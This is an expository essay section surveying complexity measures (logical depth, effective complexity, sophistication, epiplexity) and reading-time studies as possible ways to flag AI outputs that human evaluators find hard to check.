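It is harder to say how much computation the actual search took. In the announcement, reproduced in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge thanked Fable "for working during the world cup final". This suggests that the final search took hours, after decades of failed human work and a training run on much of the mathematical literature. To flag outputs by the effort behind them, we would first have to decide which of these efforts to count, and under most choices we would flag a result that a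 student can check.

Logical depth does not depend on this history, only on the fastest near-shortest program, whether or not anyone used it. The formula for the map is 69 characters without spaces, or 552 bits. In an ordinary programming language, a program that searches for the formula is unlikely to be shorter, because it would need routines for polynomials and determinants. The program that prints the formula is therefore probably close to the shortest, and it runs quickly, so the map is shallow.

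Tao's post on What's new explains a quick way to derive the formula, which need not be printed here. The derivation starts by multiplying a linear polynomial L = az + bw by a quadratic Q = cz² + dzw + ew². The product is a cubic, and a typical cubic has three linear factors. Any of them could have been L, so three different pairs (L, Q) give the same product, up to scaling, and the final map therefore has no inverse. Requiring the resultant, a²e − abd + cb², to equal 1 removes the freedom to scale L up and Q down. A nonzero resultant means that L and Q share no root. A small change to the cubic then moves its roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to L, and the map is invertible near each point.

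This leaves four dimensions. To get down to three, fix the z²w coefficient of the cubic, ad + bc, at 1. Tao's "miracle" is that three free variables a, y and z then describe all the remaining pairs by polynomials (this z is a new variable, unrelated to the one in L and Q):

b = 1 + ay  
c = 1 − (3/2)ay + a²z  
d = (1 − bc)/a  
e = (1 + abd − cb²)/a²

The divisions by a and a² are exact. The other three coefficients of the cubic (ac, ae + bd and be) give a map from three variables to three with Jacobian determinant −1. This is Alpöge's map, up to trivial changes of variable. A computer algebra system can carry out the whole construction in a moment, but finding it took people decades and an AI system.

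The formula's low logical depth gives the right result, but only because the formula is short. The recommendation to leave the eastern market is just as short and gets the same result, even though nobody can check it.

A longer output avoids this difficulty. One example is a table of the complete prime factorisation of 2^n + 1 for every n from 1,000 to 2,000. It holds about 1.5 million bits, but a short program could generate it, given an enormous amount of computing time. Unless someone finds a much faster way to factor these numbers, the table is deep at a significance of many thousands of bits. A depth score would therefore flag the table, even though an evaluator with a laptop could check it within a day by multiplying the factors in each row and testing that each one is prime.

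Errors in the other direction are just as easy to produce. Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if running it as a program starts a long but finite computation. Such an object can be shallow, or even random, because it contains no evidence that anyone has carried out the computation. A few lines of code from an AI system might run for a century before printing an answer, and an evaluator who has to predict that answer could not tell this from the code's depth. Bennett also notes that adding zeros or random digits to a deep string hardly changes its depth, so a harmless one-line patch would get a high score if it were in the same file as a deep lookup table.

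Sunehag distinguishes the computation needed to produce a long proof from the proof's usefulness to people. OpenAI reported that its September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations took roughly 10,000 agents, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion output tokens. In Sunehag's terms, the proof improves human grasp if it gives readers methods that reduce their work on related problems, which can't be judged from the amount of computation alone. The early evidence was encouraging. A paper posted the next day used a language model to inspect the formal proof and build a further result on it, and another study explained part of the construction more accessibly.

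### Measuring the gain from a larger budget

*Complexity as advantage* (Naparstek, 2025) proposes a computable form of depth that replaces the set of all programs with a chosen family of observers. Each observer A predicts data from a source X and has an average loss L(A; X), such as the number of bits per symbol it needs to encode the data. An observer's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss achievable in the family. The complexity of the source is the variance of the regret across the observers. For two equally weighted observers whose losses differ by ΔL, the complexity is (ΔL)²/4.

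Pure noise scores near zero because no observer can predict it, and so does a simple pattern if every observer can predict it. Naparstek mixed a repeating pattern of length six with coin tosses and compared a predictor that used the last three symbols with one that used the last five. The gap between them was small for pure noise and for the pure pattern, and largest for mixtures in between.

The score depends heavily on which observers are in the family. When the observers were the compressors gzip and bz2, a periodic string scored 0.000 and structured text scored 0.194. Adding a much weaker compressor, which uses only the frequency of each symbol, raised the scores of the same strings to 1.269 and 1.203.

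To get a measure of depth, Naparstek arranges observers in a ladder with budgets b = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to B, and records the gain at each step:

ΔL_b = L(A^(b−1); X) − L(A^(b); X).

The idea is that a shallow source gives up its structure at small budgets and a deep one only at large budgets. Three numbers summarise the profile:

TailFrac_α = (sum of ΔL_j over j > αB) / (sum of all ΔL_j)

b50 = the smallest b at which the gains so far reach half the total

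D = (1/B) · (sum of b·ΔL_b) / (sum of ΔL_b)

The tail fraction is the share of the gain that arrives late, b50 is the budget by which half the gain has arrived, and D is the average budget at which gains arrive, as a fraction of B. All three should be higher for deeper sources.

Naparstek tests them on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At each step, a cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The observer tries to predict a cell's value 20 steps ahead from the starting cells within a radius r, and r is the budget.

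| Automaton | Naparstek's description | Tail fraction (α = 2/3) | Half-mass budget | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | shallow | 1.00 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Rule 30 | chaotic | 0.22 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Rule 110 | deep | 0.40 | 7 | 0.42 |

Naparstek's descriptions don't match the numbers in the table. All the gains for Rule 90 come at the last step, and Rule 90 has the highest possible score on every indicator, but Naparstek writes that the gains appear at small r and then vanish.

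The table's gains for Rule 90 are correct. Rule 90 sets a cell's new value to the XOR of its two neighbours, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. After two steps, a cell is the XOR of the starting cells two places away on either side, because the middle cell enters twice and cancels. By the same cancellation, a cell after four steps is the XOR of the starting cells four places away, and after sixteen steps it is the XOR of those sixteen places away. Twenty steps are sixteen plus four, so the result is the XOR of the four starting cells at distances 12 and 20 on either side. An observer with a radius of 19 sees only the two at distance 12. If the starting cells are independent coin tosses, the two unseen cells leave the answer a coin toss, so this observer does no better than one who sees nothing. At radius 20 the observer sees all four cells and the answer is certain, so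 the entire gain comes at r = 20, which matches the three figures in the table.

The radius controls how much of the data an observer can see, so the experiment measures how far away the relevant information lies. Little of this has to do with computation. An observer who can see the four cells needs three XOR operations, and even step-by-step simulation needs only 400 cell updates, the same number for all three rules.

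Another problem is that Naparstek's figures for Rule 30 are much lower than an ideal observer would get from a random starting row. Under that rule, flipping the starting cell 20 places to the left always flips the result, whatever the other cells contain. The observer would therefore gain nothing before radius 20 and everything at that point, and Rule 30 would get the same 1.00, 20 and 1.00 as Rule 90. Naparstek must have used a different kind of starting row or observers that fall short of ideal, but the paper does not state how the starting rows were chosen. The three indicators also stay the same if every gain shrinks by the same factor, so they don't show how large the total gain was, and a profile made of tiny estimation errors can look like a real one.

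Two of the indicators, D and the tail fraction, also depend on where the ladder ends. If Naparstek had continued to radius 40, the extra cells would not have improved the prediction for Rule 90, but D would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.50 and the tail fraction from 1.00 to zero. The half-mass budget would have stayed at 20.

Sunehag's framework avoids the main confusion by fixing the information a system receives and varying only how much computation it may do. For the automata, this would mean showing every observer all 41 starting cells and limiting the number of operations. Naparstek's description implies that an observer that knew the XOR formula would then predict Rule 90 almost at once.

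The same precaution applies to human evaluators. A test of whether more time would help two engineers review a patch should give them the same code, documentation and tools at every budget and change only the minutes allowed. If reviewers given ninety minutes also get the test logs, any improvement may come from the logs. Naparstek's formula also assumes that a larger budget never increases the loss, which holds for ideal predictors but not for people, who can change a correct verdict to a wrong one when they think for longer.

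A flat profile is also ambiguous, because a gain may appear only at a larger budget. In another of Naparstek's experiments, the data are an alternating pattern encrypted with a repeating key, and each observer can search for keys up to a certain length. The gain is zero until the search reaches the true key length, when the full gain appears at once. Similarly, if reviewers do no better after ninety minutes than after fifteen, they might never find the fault or might find it in the next ten minutes.

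## Separating structure from noise: effective complexity and epiplexity

A configuration file with 5,000 random access keys has high Kolmogorov complexity, but it gives a reviewer almost nothing to understand. A scheduling program may have a shorter description than that file and still take days to work through. Several measures are meant to capture this difference by splitting an output's description into regularities and random detail, and counting only the regularities.

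### Two-part descriptions

A two-part description specifies a model first and then the data, given the model. The model is a probability distribution over possible data, and data with probability p under the model take a further −log2 p bits. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed, recommends the model that gives the shortest total. Finzi and colleagues write that total as

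L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) − log2 P(x|H) ],

where H ranges over a set of candidate models and L(H) is the number of bits it takes to write H down. An extra detail in the model is worth including only if it shortens the second part by more than its own length.

Suppose a monitoring system sends 10,000 test messages and records a 1 for each failure and a 0 for each success. 1,000 messages fail, at random times. Suppose a program for a fair coin takes 100 bits, and stating a 10% failure rate takes another 20 bits.

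| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the record, given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| Random failures at a rate of 10% | 120 | 4,690 | 4,810 |
| This exact record, with probability 1 | about 4,810 | 0 | about 4,810 |

At a failure rate of 10%, each success takes 0.152 bits to encode and each failure takes 3.32, which gives the total of 4,690 bits. A model that assigns probability 1 to this exact record has to contain the whole record, and the shortest way to write the record is probably the 4,810-bit description that uses the failure rate.

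The principle rules out the fair coin, but it leaves a near tie between a model with 120 bits of structure and one with 4,810. Statisticians usually avoid the tie by excluding models that merely store the data. A measure that accepts any program as a model needs another rule for choosing between the two.

### Effective complexity and sophistication

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed such a rule in the 1990s. Their paper *Effective Complexity* (2004) describes an object's effective complexity as the length of "a highly compressed description of its regularities". According to *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019), they look for the models with the least total information and, among those, prefer the one with the shortest description. For the failure record, that is the 120-bit model.

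Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, made the definition exact. Let E be a probability distribution over strings that a program can compute. K(E) is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and H(E) is its entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify one draw from it. The total information is K(E) + H(E). The effective complexity of x is then

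min{ K(E) : x is typical of E, and K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ }.

A string x is typical of E if E(x) is at least 2^(−H(E)(1+δ)), meaning x is not much less likely than an ordinary draw. The user chooses the tolerances δ and Δ.

Without the typicality condition, a bad model could have lower total information than the correct one. A model of the failure record with a failure rate of 1% has an entropy of only 808 bits, so its total information is about 930 bits, compared with 4,810 for the correct model. But it assigns the actual record a probability of about 2^(−6,774), whereas a typical draw from the model has a probability near 2^(−808). The record is not typical of the model, so the condition excludes the model.

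Ay and colleagues prove that random strings have low effective complexity. The uniform distribution over all strings of the same length is an acceptable model for them, and describing it takes only enough bits to state the length. For a million random bits, that is a few dozen bits plus a constant that depends on the programming language. They also prove that for every length n, some strings have effective complexity close to n. But if Δ is a little larger than n, the uniform distribution becomes an acceptable model for every n-bit string, so all of them have low effective complexity.

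Moshe Koppel's sophistication, from the late 1980s, is a similar measure. In a simplified version that Finzi and colleagues quote, a finite set S replaces the probability distribution:

nsoph_c(x) = min{ K(S) : x is in S, and K(x|S) > log2 |S| − c }.

The condition requires x to be a random-looking member of S, so that even for someone who has S, no description of x is much shorter than its position in a list of the members. For the failure record, S could be the set of all records with 10,000 entries and exactly 1,000 failures. A short program describes this set, and picking out one member takes about 4,684 bits. Ay and colleagues show that effective complexity agrees with a set-based measure of this kind up to logarithmic terms when the tolerances match.

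### High effective complexity requires extreme depth

Ay and colleagues also found that effective complexity has a threshold above which logical depth becomes astronomically large. The threshold is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the number K(x). For a million-bit string this is about 30 bits plus some constants. (The theorem has a technical condition that most strings satisfy.)

Above the threshold, the depth of x exceeds f(K(x)) for any increasing function f that a short program can compute. This holds even when f grows extremely fast. For example, f(n) could be a tower of n copies of n, each the exponent of the one below, which has roughly 10^154 digits at n = 4.

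To see why, suppose x is less deep than this, so some near-shortest program prints it within the time f allows. Consider the set of all strings that programs of at most that length can print within that time. A short program can list the set, because it needs only the length limit and the rule f. The set contains x, and picking x out of it takes about as many bits as the near-shortest program. The uniform distribution over the set is therefore an acceptable model of x. Its description takes only a few dozen bits plus constants, so x has low effective complexity.

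This limits the measure's use for flagging outputs. Any output that a near-shortest program can print in a feasible time scores near the minimum, whatever it contains. Under Bennett's slow growth law, an AI system is also extremely unlikely to produce an output deep enough to score higher unless something just as deep went into it. A large software library and a page of coin tosses would almost certainly get similar scores. *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (2010) similarly shows that, under fairly mild conditions, random sources whose statistics do not change over time typically produce long outputs that are effectively simple.

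Nobody can prove that a particular string is an exception either. Effective complexity is at most K(x) + Δ, so a proof that a string's effective complexity is high would also prove that its K(x) is high, and Chaitin's theorem rules out such proofs beyond a fixed limit. Finzi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for sophistication and put the limit at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. They contrast this with the terabytes of information in the largest AI models.

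Low scores are also hard to certify. Showing that the 120-bit model of the failure record is acceptable means showing that its total information is within Δ of K(x), which requires a lower bound on K(x). Chaitin's theorem again prevents us from proving such a bound for any fairly long record. A compressed file does give a guaranteed upper bound, since effective complexity cannot exceed K(x) + Δ, but that bound includes all the noise as well as the structure.

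### Which patterns count

The philosopher James McAllister objected in 2003 that an object has no unique effective complexity. With real data, what counts as a regularity depends on the interests of the people studying it. A climate scientist may treat the slow trend in a temperature record as structure and the daily swings as noise, while a weather forecaster needs them. For a string with no physical meaning, McAllister argued, the effective complexity can range from near zero to the full Kolmogorov complexity, depending on the rule chosen for separating regularities from noise.

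An engineer who uses the failure record to judge how reliable the network is needs the failure rate, which is part of the 120-bit model. A customer who was cut off at 3:15 needs to know exactly which messages failed, so for the customer the positions of the failures are structure, and the score rises to about 4,810 bits.

*Effective Complexity: In Which Sense is It Informative?* (2020), a reply to McAllister, reports his conclusion that Kolmogorov complexity measures information better than effective complexity does. But Gell-Mann and Lloyd had already accepted much of his premise. According to *Measuring complexity* (2019), they acknowledged that effective complexity is subjective because the observer decides which features are regular. *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* reports that they also recognised that their general rule would make everything simple unless they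 added further conditions.

Ay and colleagues build such conditions into the definition by restricting the models that count. They imagine a physicist who wants a theory of the universe to explain why the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is close to 1/137. The physicist rejects any model in which that value is an accident. Restricting the models never lowers the score, so this physicist tends to find the universe more complex than a colleague who regards the constant as random.

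McAllister's objection is serious if effective complexity is meant to measure how much information an object contains. It matters less when measuring what an evaluator can judge, because that should depend on the question. An engineer deciding whether a patch can charge a customer twice needs to understand the payment code but can ignore the wording of the help page. The right conditions are hard to write down, because someone would have to list in advance every pattern in the patch that matters to double charging, and making that list is a large part of the review. Extra conditions also never lower the score, so whoever writes the list can raise the score towards K(x) by adding to it.

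### Epiplexity limits the observer's computation

Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity in January 2026. They argue that effective complexity and sophistication fail for real observers because both measures allow the model unlimited running time. Given enough computation, a short program could simulate the mixing of two fluids exactly. The complicated patterns would add nothing to the program's length, even though no actual observer could run it.

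They therefore allow only models that are fast enough. A T-time model is a program that can do two things with n-bit data, each within T(n) steps. It can compute the probability of any given string, and it can draw a random string from the same distribution. Most neural networks that predict sequences meet both requirements. If X is a random variable whose values are n-bit strings, the best model P* is the T-time program P that minimises

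|P| + E[ log2 1/P(X) ],

where |P| is the program's length and E is the average over the values of X. If several programs tie, the shortest one counts. The two parts of the total give the two measures:

S_T(X) = |P*|, the epiplexity, and

H_T(X) = E[ log2 1/P*(X) ], the time-bounded entropy.

S_T is the structure that an observer with time T can extract, and H_T is what looks random to that observer. Giving the observer more time cannot increase their sum, but it can increase either one alone.

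The clearest gain over earlier measures is in the treatment of pseudorandom data. Suppose a generator turns a random key into n bits, and no polynomial-time test can tell its outputs from truly random strings with an advantage above ε. Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers

n − 2 − nε < H(X) ≤ n + c and S(X) ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. The million bits generated from a 256-bit key would therefore have about a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The short program that gave this file a low K^t does not help here, because X covers the outputs of all 2^256 possible keys. A model with one key built in would predict one output perfectly and fail on the rest.

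It is harder to prove that anything has high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues show that if one-way functions exist (in a slightly stronger sense than usual), there are random variables whose epiplexity for polynomial-time observers grows at least in proportion to log n. This guaranteed amount grows very slowly, increasing by only half when n goes from a million bits to a billion. The proof is a counting argument that does not identify any such variable. Estimates for natural data grow much faster, roughly as a power of the amount of data, but they are based on experiments with neural networks.

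### More computation can reveal less structure

An observer with less computation sometimes needs a longer model. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine how patterns of cells change on a grid. Someone who can run the rules for as many steps as necessary needs no other model to predict the grid. Someone who can't needs a longer model that describes which shapes stay still, which ones travel and what happens when they collide. Similarly, a reviewer who is allowed to read a script but not run it may need a longer model to predict what it does than a reviewer who can run it.

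Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on Rule 54, a cellular automaton of the same kind as Rule 30 and Rule 90. They trained one network to predict the final row directly and another to work through the intermediate rows. At low compute budgets, the direct network gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose with the budget, presumably because it learned more of the recurring patterns. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step network gave the shorter description, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. A stronger observer's epiplexity score can therefore be higher or lower than a weaker observer's.

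A related experiment compared three automata by training language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns and had little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy. Rule 30 had the maximum time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity, since the networks made no progress on it. Rule 54 had moderate time-bounded entropy and the most epiplexity. A measure of structure should order the rules this way, but K cannot, because the three programs that generate the data are almost the same length.

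Hidden information can also make data harder to model than to generate. Finzi and colleagues ran Rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and asked a network to predict the result with the first few starting cells hidden. The computation needed to reach the best possible prediction grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as expected if the network had to consider every possible combination. With only a few cells hidden, the measured epiplexity was higher than with none, because the network had to learn to infer the missing cells as well as apply the rule. The program that produced the data does no inference. Evaluators face a similar asymmetry when an AI system gives them a plan without the assumptions behind it.

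Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already has. Finzi and colleagues define conditional epiplexity, in which the model receives other data, or a fixed string, as input that doesn't count toward the measure. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, gives the example of a program that simulates financial crises. A risk model that receives only the simulated price paths has to learn their structure from them. If it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the paths can collapse.

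### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all fast programs for the best one, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They measure what a network has learned by the length of a description of its training process, from which one can rebuild the weights. The size of the stored weights would be a poor measure, because the file is just as large if the network learned almost nothing.

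The simpler of their two methods is prequential coding. The network starts with random weights. Before it trains on each piece of data, one encodes that piece using the network's current predictions, and then the network trains on it. A decoder that starts from the same random weights can decode the first piece, train on it in the same way, decode the next piece, and so on. At the end it has both the data and the trained network. Subtracting the length of the data under the final network leaves an estimate of the length of the network alone:

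|P| ≈ Σ [ log2 1/P_i(Z_i) − log2 1/P_M(Z_i) ].

Z_i is the piece of data at step i, P_i is the network just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the final network. On a graph of loss (the number of bits per token needed to encode the data) against training, this sum is the area between the curve and the final loss. The area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once and then stays flat. It is largest when the loss falls steadily over a long stretch of training.

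Suppose a network trains once through a million tokens. Its loss averages 2.3 bits per token during training and is 2.0 bits at the end. Encoding the tokens as the network trains takes 2.3 million bits, and encoding them with the final network takes 2.0 million. The difference is 300,000 bits of structure, or about 37 kilobytes. Training software usually reports loss in natural-logarithm units, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. If the losses above were in those units, the difference would be about 433,000 bits.

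This result comes from one training run, whereas epiplexity is defined by the model with the shortest total description. For another million tokens from the same source, the run above gives a description with 300,000 bits of structure and 2,000,000 bits of entropy, or 2.3 million bits in total. Suppose a second run, with a different learning rate, averages 2.25 bits per token and ends at 2.05. It gives 200,000 bits of structure and 2,050,000 bits of entropy, or 2.25 million in total. Because this description is shorter, the estimate of epiplexity falls by a third, although the data have not changed. Anyone comparing two sets of outputs would have to tune the training equally well for both.

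The computation also has to fit the time limit. Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and applying it to D′ further tokens takes about 2ND′. With ten million weights and D and D′ both equal to a million, the total is about 8 × 10^13 operations. For a given limit, Finzi and colleagues vary N and D to find the combination with the shortest total description.

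They do not regard the prequential estimate as rigorous. Like an estimate of computational depth, it subtracts one upper bound from another, and it relies on symmetry of information, which can fail under a time limit. A program of about the estimated length may reproduce the network, but nothing guarantees that it finishes within that limit.

### Teacher and student networks

The more rigorous method, which Finzi and colleagues call requential coding, describes a network without describing any real training data. A "teacher" network trains on the real data in the ordinary way. A "student" network then trains on artificial data that the teacher generates at successive stages of its own training. The decoder has an exact copy of the student, so the encoder only has to convey how the teacher's data differ from what the student would have generated. At each step this takes about

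KL + log2(1 + KL) + 4 bits,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the teacher's distribution is from the student's. It is zero if the two are identical. Random detail that both networks would produce alike therefore adds almost nothing to the description, and the sum over all the steps is the length of a code that rebuilds the student.

Suppose the divergence in the million-token example averages 0.08 bits per token, and training proceeds in 100 steps of 10,000 tokens. Each step then has a divergence of 800 bits and an overhead of about 14 bits. Over all 100 steps, the divergence totals 80,000 bits and the overhead about 1,400 bits. If each token were a separate step, the fixed overhead of 4 bits per step would add 4 million bits, far more than the divergence itself, so the method needs large steps.

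The prequential estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one. Finzi and colleagues compared the two on four groups of data, including automata, the problems with hidden information, and natural data. The estimates correlated well, especially within a group, but this isn't guaranteed for other data. Requential coding takes two to ten times as long because the teacher has to keep generating data. Finzi and colleagues recommend the loss curve (prequential) for rough rankings and the teacher-student method (requential) when accuracy matters.

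### What a flag based on epiplexity would need

A flag based on epiplexity would avoid one of the worst errors of a flag based on K. A collection of random keys has almost no epiplexity, so the flag would not warn a reviewer about data that contain nothing to understand. Epiplexity also makes the computation limit explicit, and conditional epiplexity can account for background knowledge. However, the limit is a number of machine operations, and nobody knows how many operations correspond to what an engineer can do in ninety minutes with a debugger.

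A more basic obstacle is that epiplexity describes a source of data, while an evaluator has to accept or reject one output. Finzi and colleagues take X to be an entire dataset, usually a large collection of independent samples. One can apply the formula to a single string by letting X take only that value, but the result is unstable. For the failure record, the 120-bit model and the model that stores the record have almost equal totals. The choice of programming language could change the totals by a few bits, which is enough to determine whether the epiplexity is 120 bits or 4,810. With many records from the same source, a model that stores one of them does badly on the others, so the totals are no longer close.

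The loss-curve method has a similar problem with short outputs. On a 5,000-token proof, a network that starts with random weights would use most of the tokens to learn which symbols are common, so the area under the curve would mainly measure the notation. Starting from a trained language model would avoid this, and Finzi and colleagues mention conditioning on such a model but do not pursue it. Even then, there would be no second sample from the same source on which to measure the final loss. If the final loss were measured on the same 5,000 tokens, a network that had memorised the proof would appear to have learned a great deal of structure.

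The amount of data affects the score even for large collections. The loss of a language model usually falls as a power of the number of training tokens, with some exponent β. For a dataset of D tokens and unlimited computation, Finzi and colleagues derive an epiplexity of

β/(1 − β) · D0^β · D^(1−β),

where D0 is another constant of the data. If β is 0.3, doubling the dataset multiplies the score by about 1.6. Ten thousand proofs from one AI system and twenty thousand from another are therefore not comparable until one cuts the larger set down to size.

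An auditor could still use epiplexity to compare whole categories of output. For example, the auditor could collect equal amounts of an AI system's database code and interface code, train the same kind of network on each, and send more reviewers to the category with the higher score. But the score doesn't separate correct work from faulty work, because epiplexity measures how much there is to learn from the data, and wrong answers can be just as learnable as right ones. A set of 100,000 addition problems with correct answers has nearly the same epiplexity as a copy in which every answer is too large by one, because the rule for the faulty copy is only a few bits longer. If the errors were random, they would mostly add to the time-bounded entropy, so epiplexity would not identify them either.

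The published experiments concern the choice of training data, so they do not test this use. In one, Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games, with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict and gave higher epiplexity, at least with enough computation. After further training, the networks that had seen the position first were about as accurate on chess puzzles as the others and significantly better at judging which side was ahead.

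Finzi and colleagues estimated that, among the natural data they studied, a collection of web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random. They suggest that this ranking helps explain why training on text transfers so widely to other tasks. They also reanalysed an earlier study that trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens. A method that favoured data on which the loss was falling fastest produced higher epiplexity and better results on later tasks than ordinary sampling did. They caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task, since the structure a network has learned may be irrelevant to it.

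High epiplexity is desirable in all of these experiments because it means a network has more to learn from the data. A flag for outputs that are hard for humans to check would treat the same score as a warning. Both interpretations could be right for human evaluators at different times. A team reviewing its first ten modules from an AI system with a consistent but unfamiliar design may find them very hard to judge, then review the next hundred quickly because it has learned the design. The score for the whole collection would stay the same even as the modules became easier for the team to review.

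## Testing complexity scores against what people find hard

Every complexity score we can compute comes from a stand-in model, and only experiments can show whether it tracks what a human evaluator finds hard. Researchers who study reading, memory, programming and chess have run many relevant experiments, mostly without AI outputs in mind. The scores predict difficulty best for single words and short patterns, and much less well for whole programs, which are closer to what a reviewer has to accept or reject.

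### Surprisal and reading time

A word's surprisal is the number of bits a language model needs to encode it. Psycholinguists use surprisal to predict how long people spend reading each word. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites studies that found people spend longer on words with higher surprisal, in eleven languages and in more than 2.2 million observations from six English datasets. In the English data the slowdown was proportional to surprisal, so a ten-bit word slowed readers about twice as much as a five-bit word.

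A language model that predicts text better can be a worse stand-in for a human reader. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace, and eye-tracking data from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. They first predicted the times from simple properties such as a word's length and its position in the sentence, then measured how much adding each model's surprisal improved the fit. In every family, the smallest model improved the fit most, and each larger model improved it less than the one before. The larger models gave high probabilities to names, nouns and adjectives at which human readers still slowed down.

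In a second paper, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), they found that most models of contemporary size fit reading times best after about two billion training tokens, and then got worse. Larger models might have fit worse because they had memorised the test texts, but Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, ruled this out as the main cause. They trained three models with 28 to 162 million parameters on text that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any of five reading datasets. The larger models still fit worse on all five. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the finding to brain scans.

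Michaelov and Levy (2026) suggest in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that reading time may depend mainly on the last word or two, because the eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, before the brain has fully processed what came earlier. They compared many saved versions of models from three families. The more strongly a model's surprisal correlated with bigram statistics (how often one word follows another), the more strongly it correlated with reading times. For the Pythia family and the time readers spent on a word before first leaving it, these two correlations were themselves correlated at 0.97 in one dataset and 0.99 in the other.

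The newest results show a less clear pattern. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models on the same 30 billion tokens and tested them on three sets of eye-tracking data. The last three columns of the table give the improvement in fit to total reading time. These values depend on the number of observations, so they are comparable only within a row.

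| Text | Readers | Perplexity | Mean time per word | Gain, 14M parameters | Gain, 160M | Gain, 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 30 | 60.9 | 282 ms | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 98 | 46.6 | 290 ms | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 39 | 31.5 | 359 ms | 100 | 100 | 28 |

Surprisal from the largest model predicted reading times best for the novel and by far the worst for the encyclopedia-style passages. Genre alone can't explain this, because the novel is a translation of Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*, and Oh, Zhu and Schuler found that smaller models did better on the English original. By late 2026, there was strong evidence that surprisal predicts reading time, but no general rule for choosing the size of the model.

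The choice of layer matters too. According to *The Depth of a Prediction*, Kuribayashi and colleagues calculated surprisal from every layer of 30 models and found that intermediate layers fit reading times better than the final one. They picked the best layer on the same data they used to measure its fit, which makes the fit look better than it is. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) adds that surprisal from shallow layers better fits fast measures such as gaze duration, while surprisal from deeper layers better fits slower ones. Reviewing a patch for ninety minutes is very different from glancing at a word for a quarter of a second, so the case for small models may not apply to code review.

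Perplexity is the inverse of the (geometric) average probability that a model gives each token, so a high value means unpredictable text. Ranking the three texts by the perplexity column gives the reverse of their order by reading time. The comparison isn't clean, because different people read the three texts and the readers of the encyclopedia-style passages had to answer comprehension questions. Still, a score that predicts which words slow a reader down within a text may be useless for comparing whole texts. Even within a text the effect can be small. In the news reports, surprisal's correlation with total reading time was at most 0.23, so it explained at most about 5% of the variance.

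*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) tested scores designed for whole passages, including traditional readability formulas, commercial systems used in schools and frontier language models. All predicted adults' reading ease poorly compared with the word properties psycholinguists ordinarily use.

### Memory for sequences of tones

Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, came closer to testing how well people check. Their participants heard a sequence made of two tones, A and B, over and over, and had to respond when one tone was wrong. The researchers scored each sequence by its shortest description in a small language with instructions to stay on the same tone, switch to the other, or repeat a group of instructions. Longer repeats add almost nothing to the score, so AAABBB and AAABBBAAABBB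 score the same.

With ten sequences of 16 tones, the score correlated at 0.98 with a measure that combined speed and errors. On the most complex sequences, participants caught only 41% of the wrong tones. The correlation fell to 0.63 for sequences of 12 tones and 0.62 for those of eight. With six tones, the effect vanished once the researchers left out the sequence AAAAAA, presumably because people can remember six tones without compressing them. The 0.98 comes from averages over participants, for ten sequences that varied widely in complexity. Predictions of one person's verdict on one sequence would be much less accurate.

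Planton and colleagues also compared their score with several rivals on pooled data from 113 participants and 88 sequences. They used the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. A lead of ten points is usually considered decisive. As the only predictor, their score beat Lempel–Ziv complexity by 376 points and the entropy of pairs of tones by 247. They could not include an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity based on small Turing machines, because it had no values for the 16-tone sequences.

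The best predictor was the complexity of the shortest description that keeps runs of identical tones together. Without that restriction, the shortest description of ABBAAB in the language is AB, BA, AB, with a complexity of 5. But people seem to hear the sequence as A, BB, AA, B, because they group identical tones, and the shortest description that keeps those groups has a complexity of 9. Applying the restriction to every sequence improved the criterion by another 50 points. The researchers thought of this change after seeing people struggle with such a sequence, so it needs a test on new ones. It fits the earlier objection that K^t doesn't count the work of finding a description, since people may never find the shortest one.

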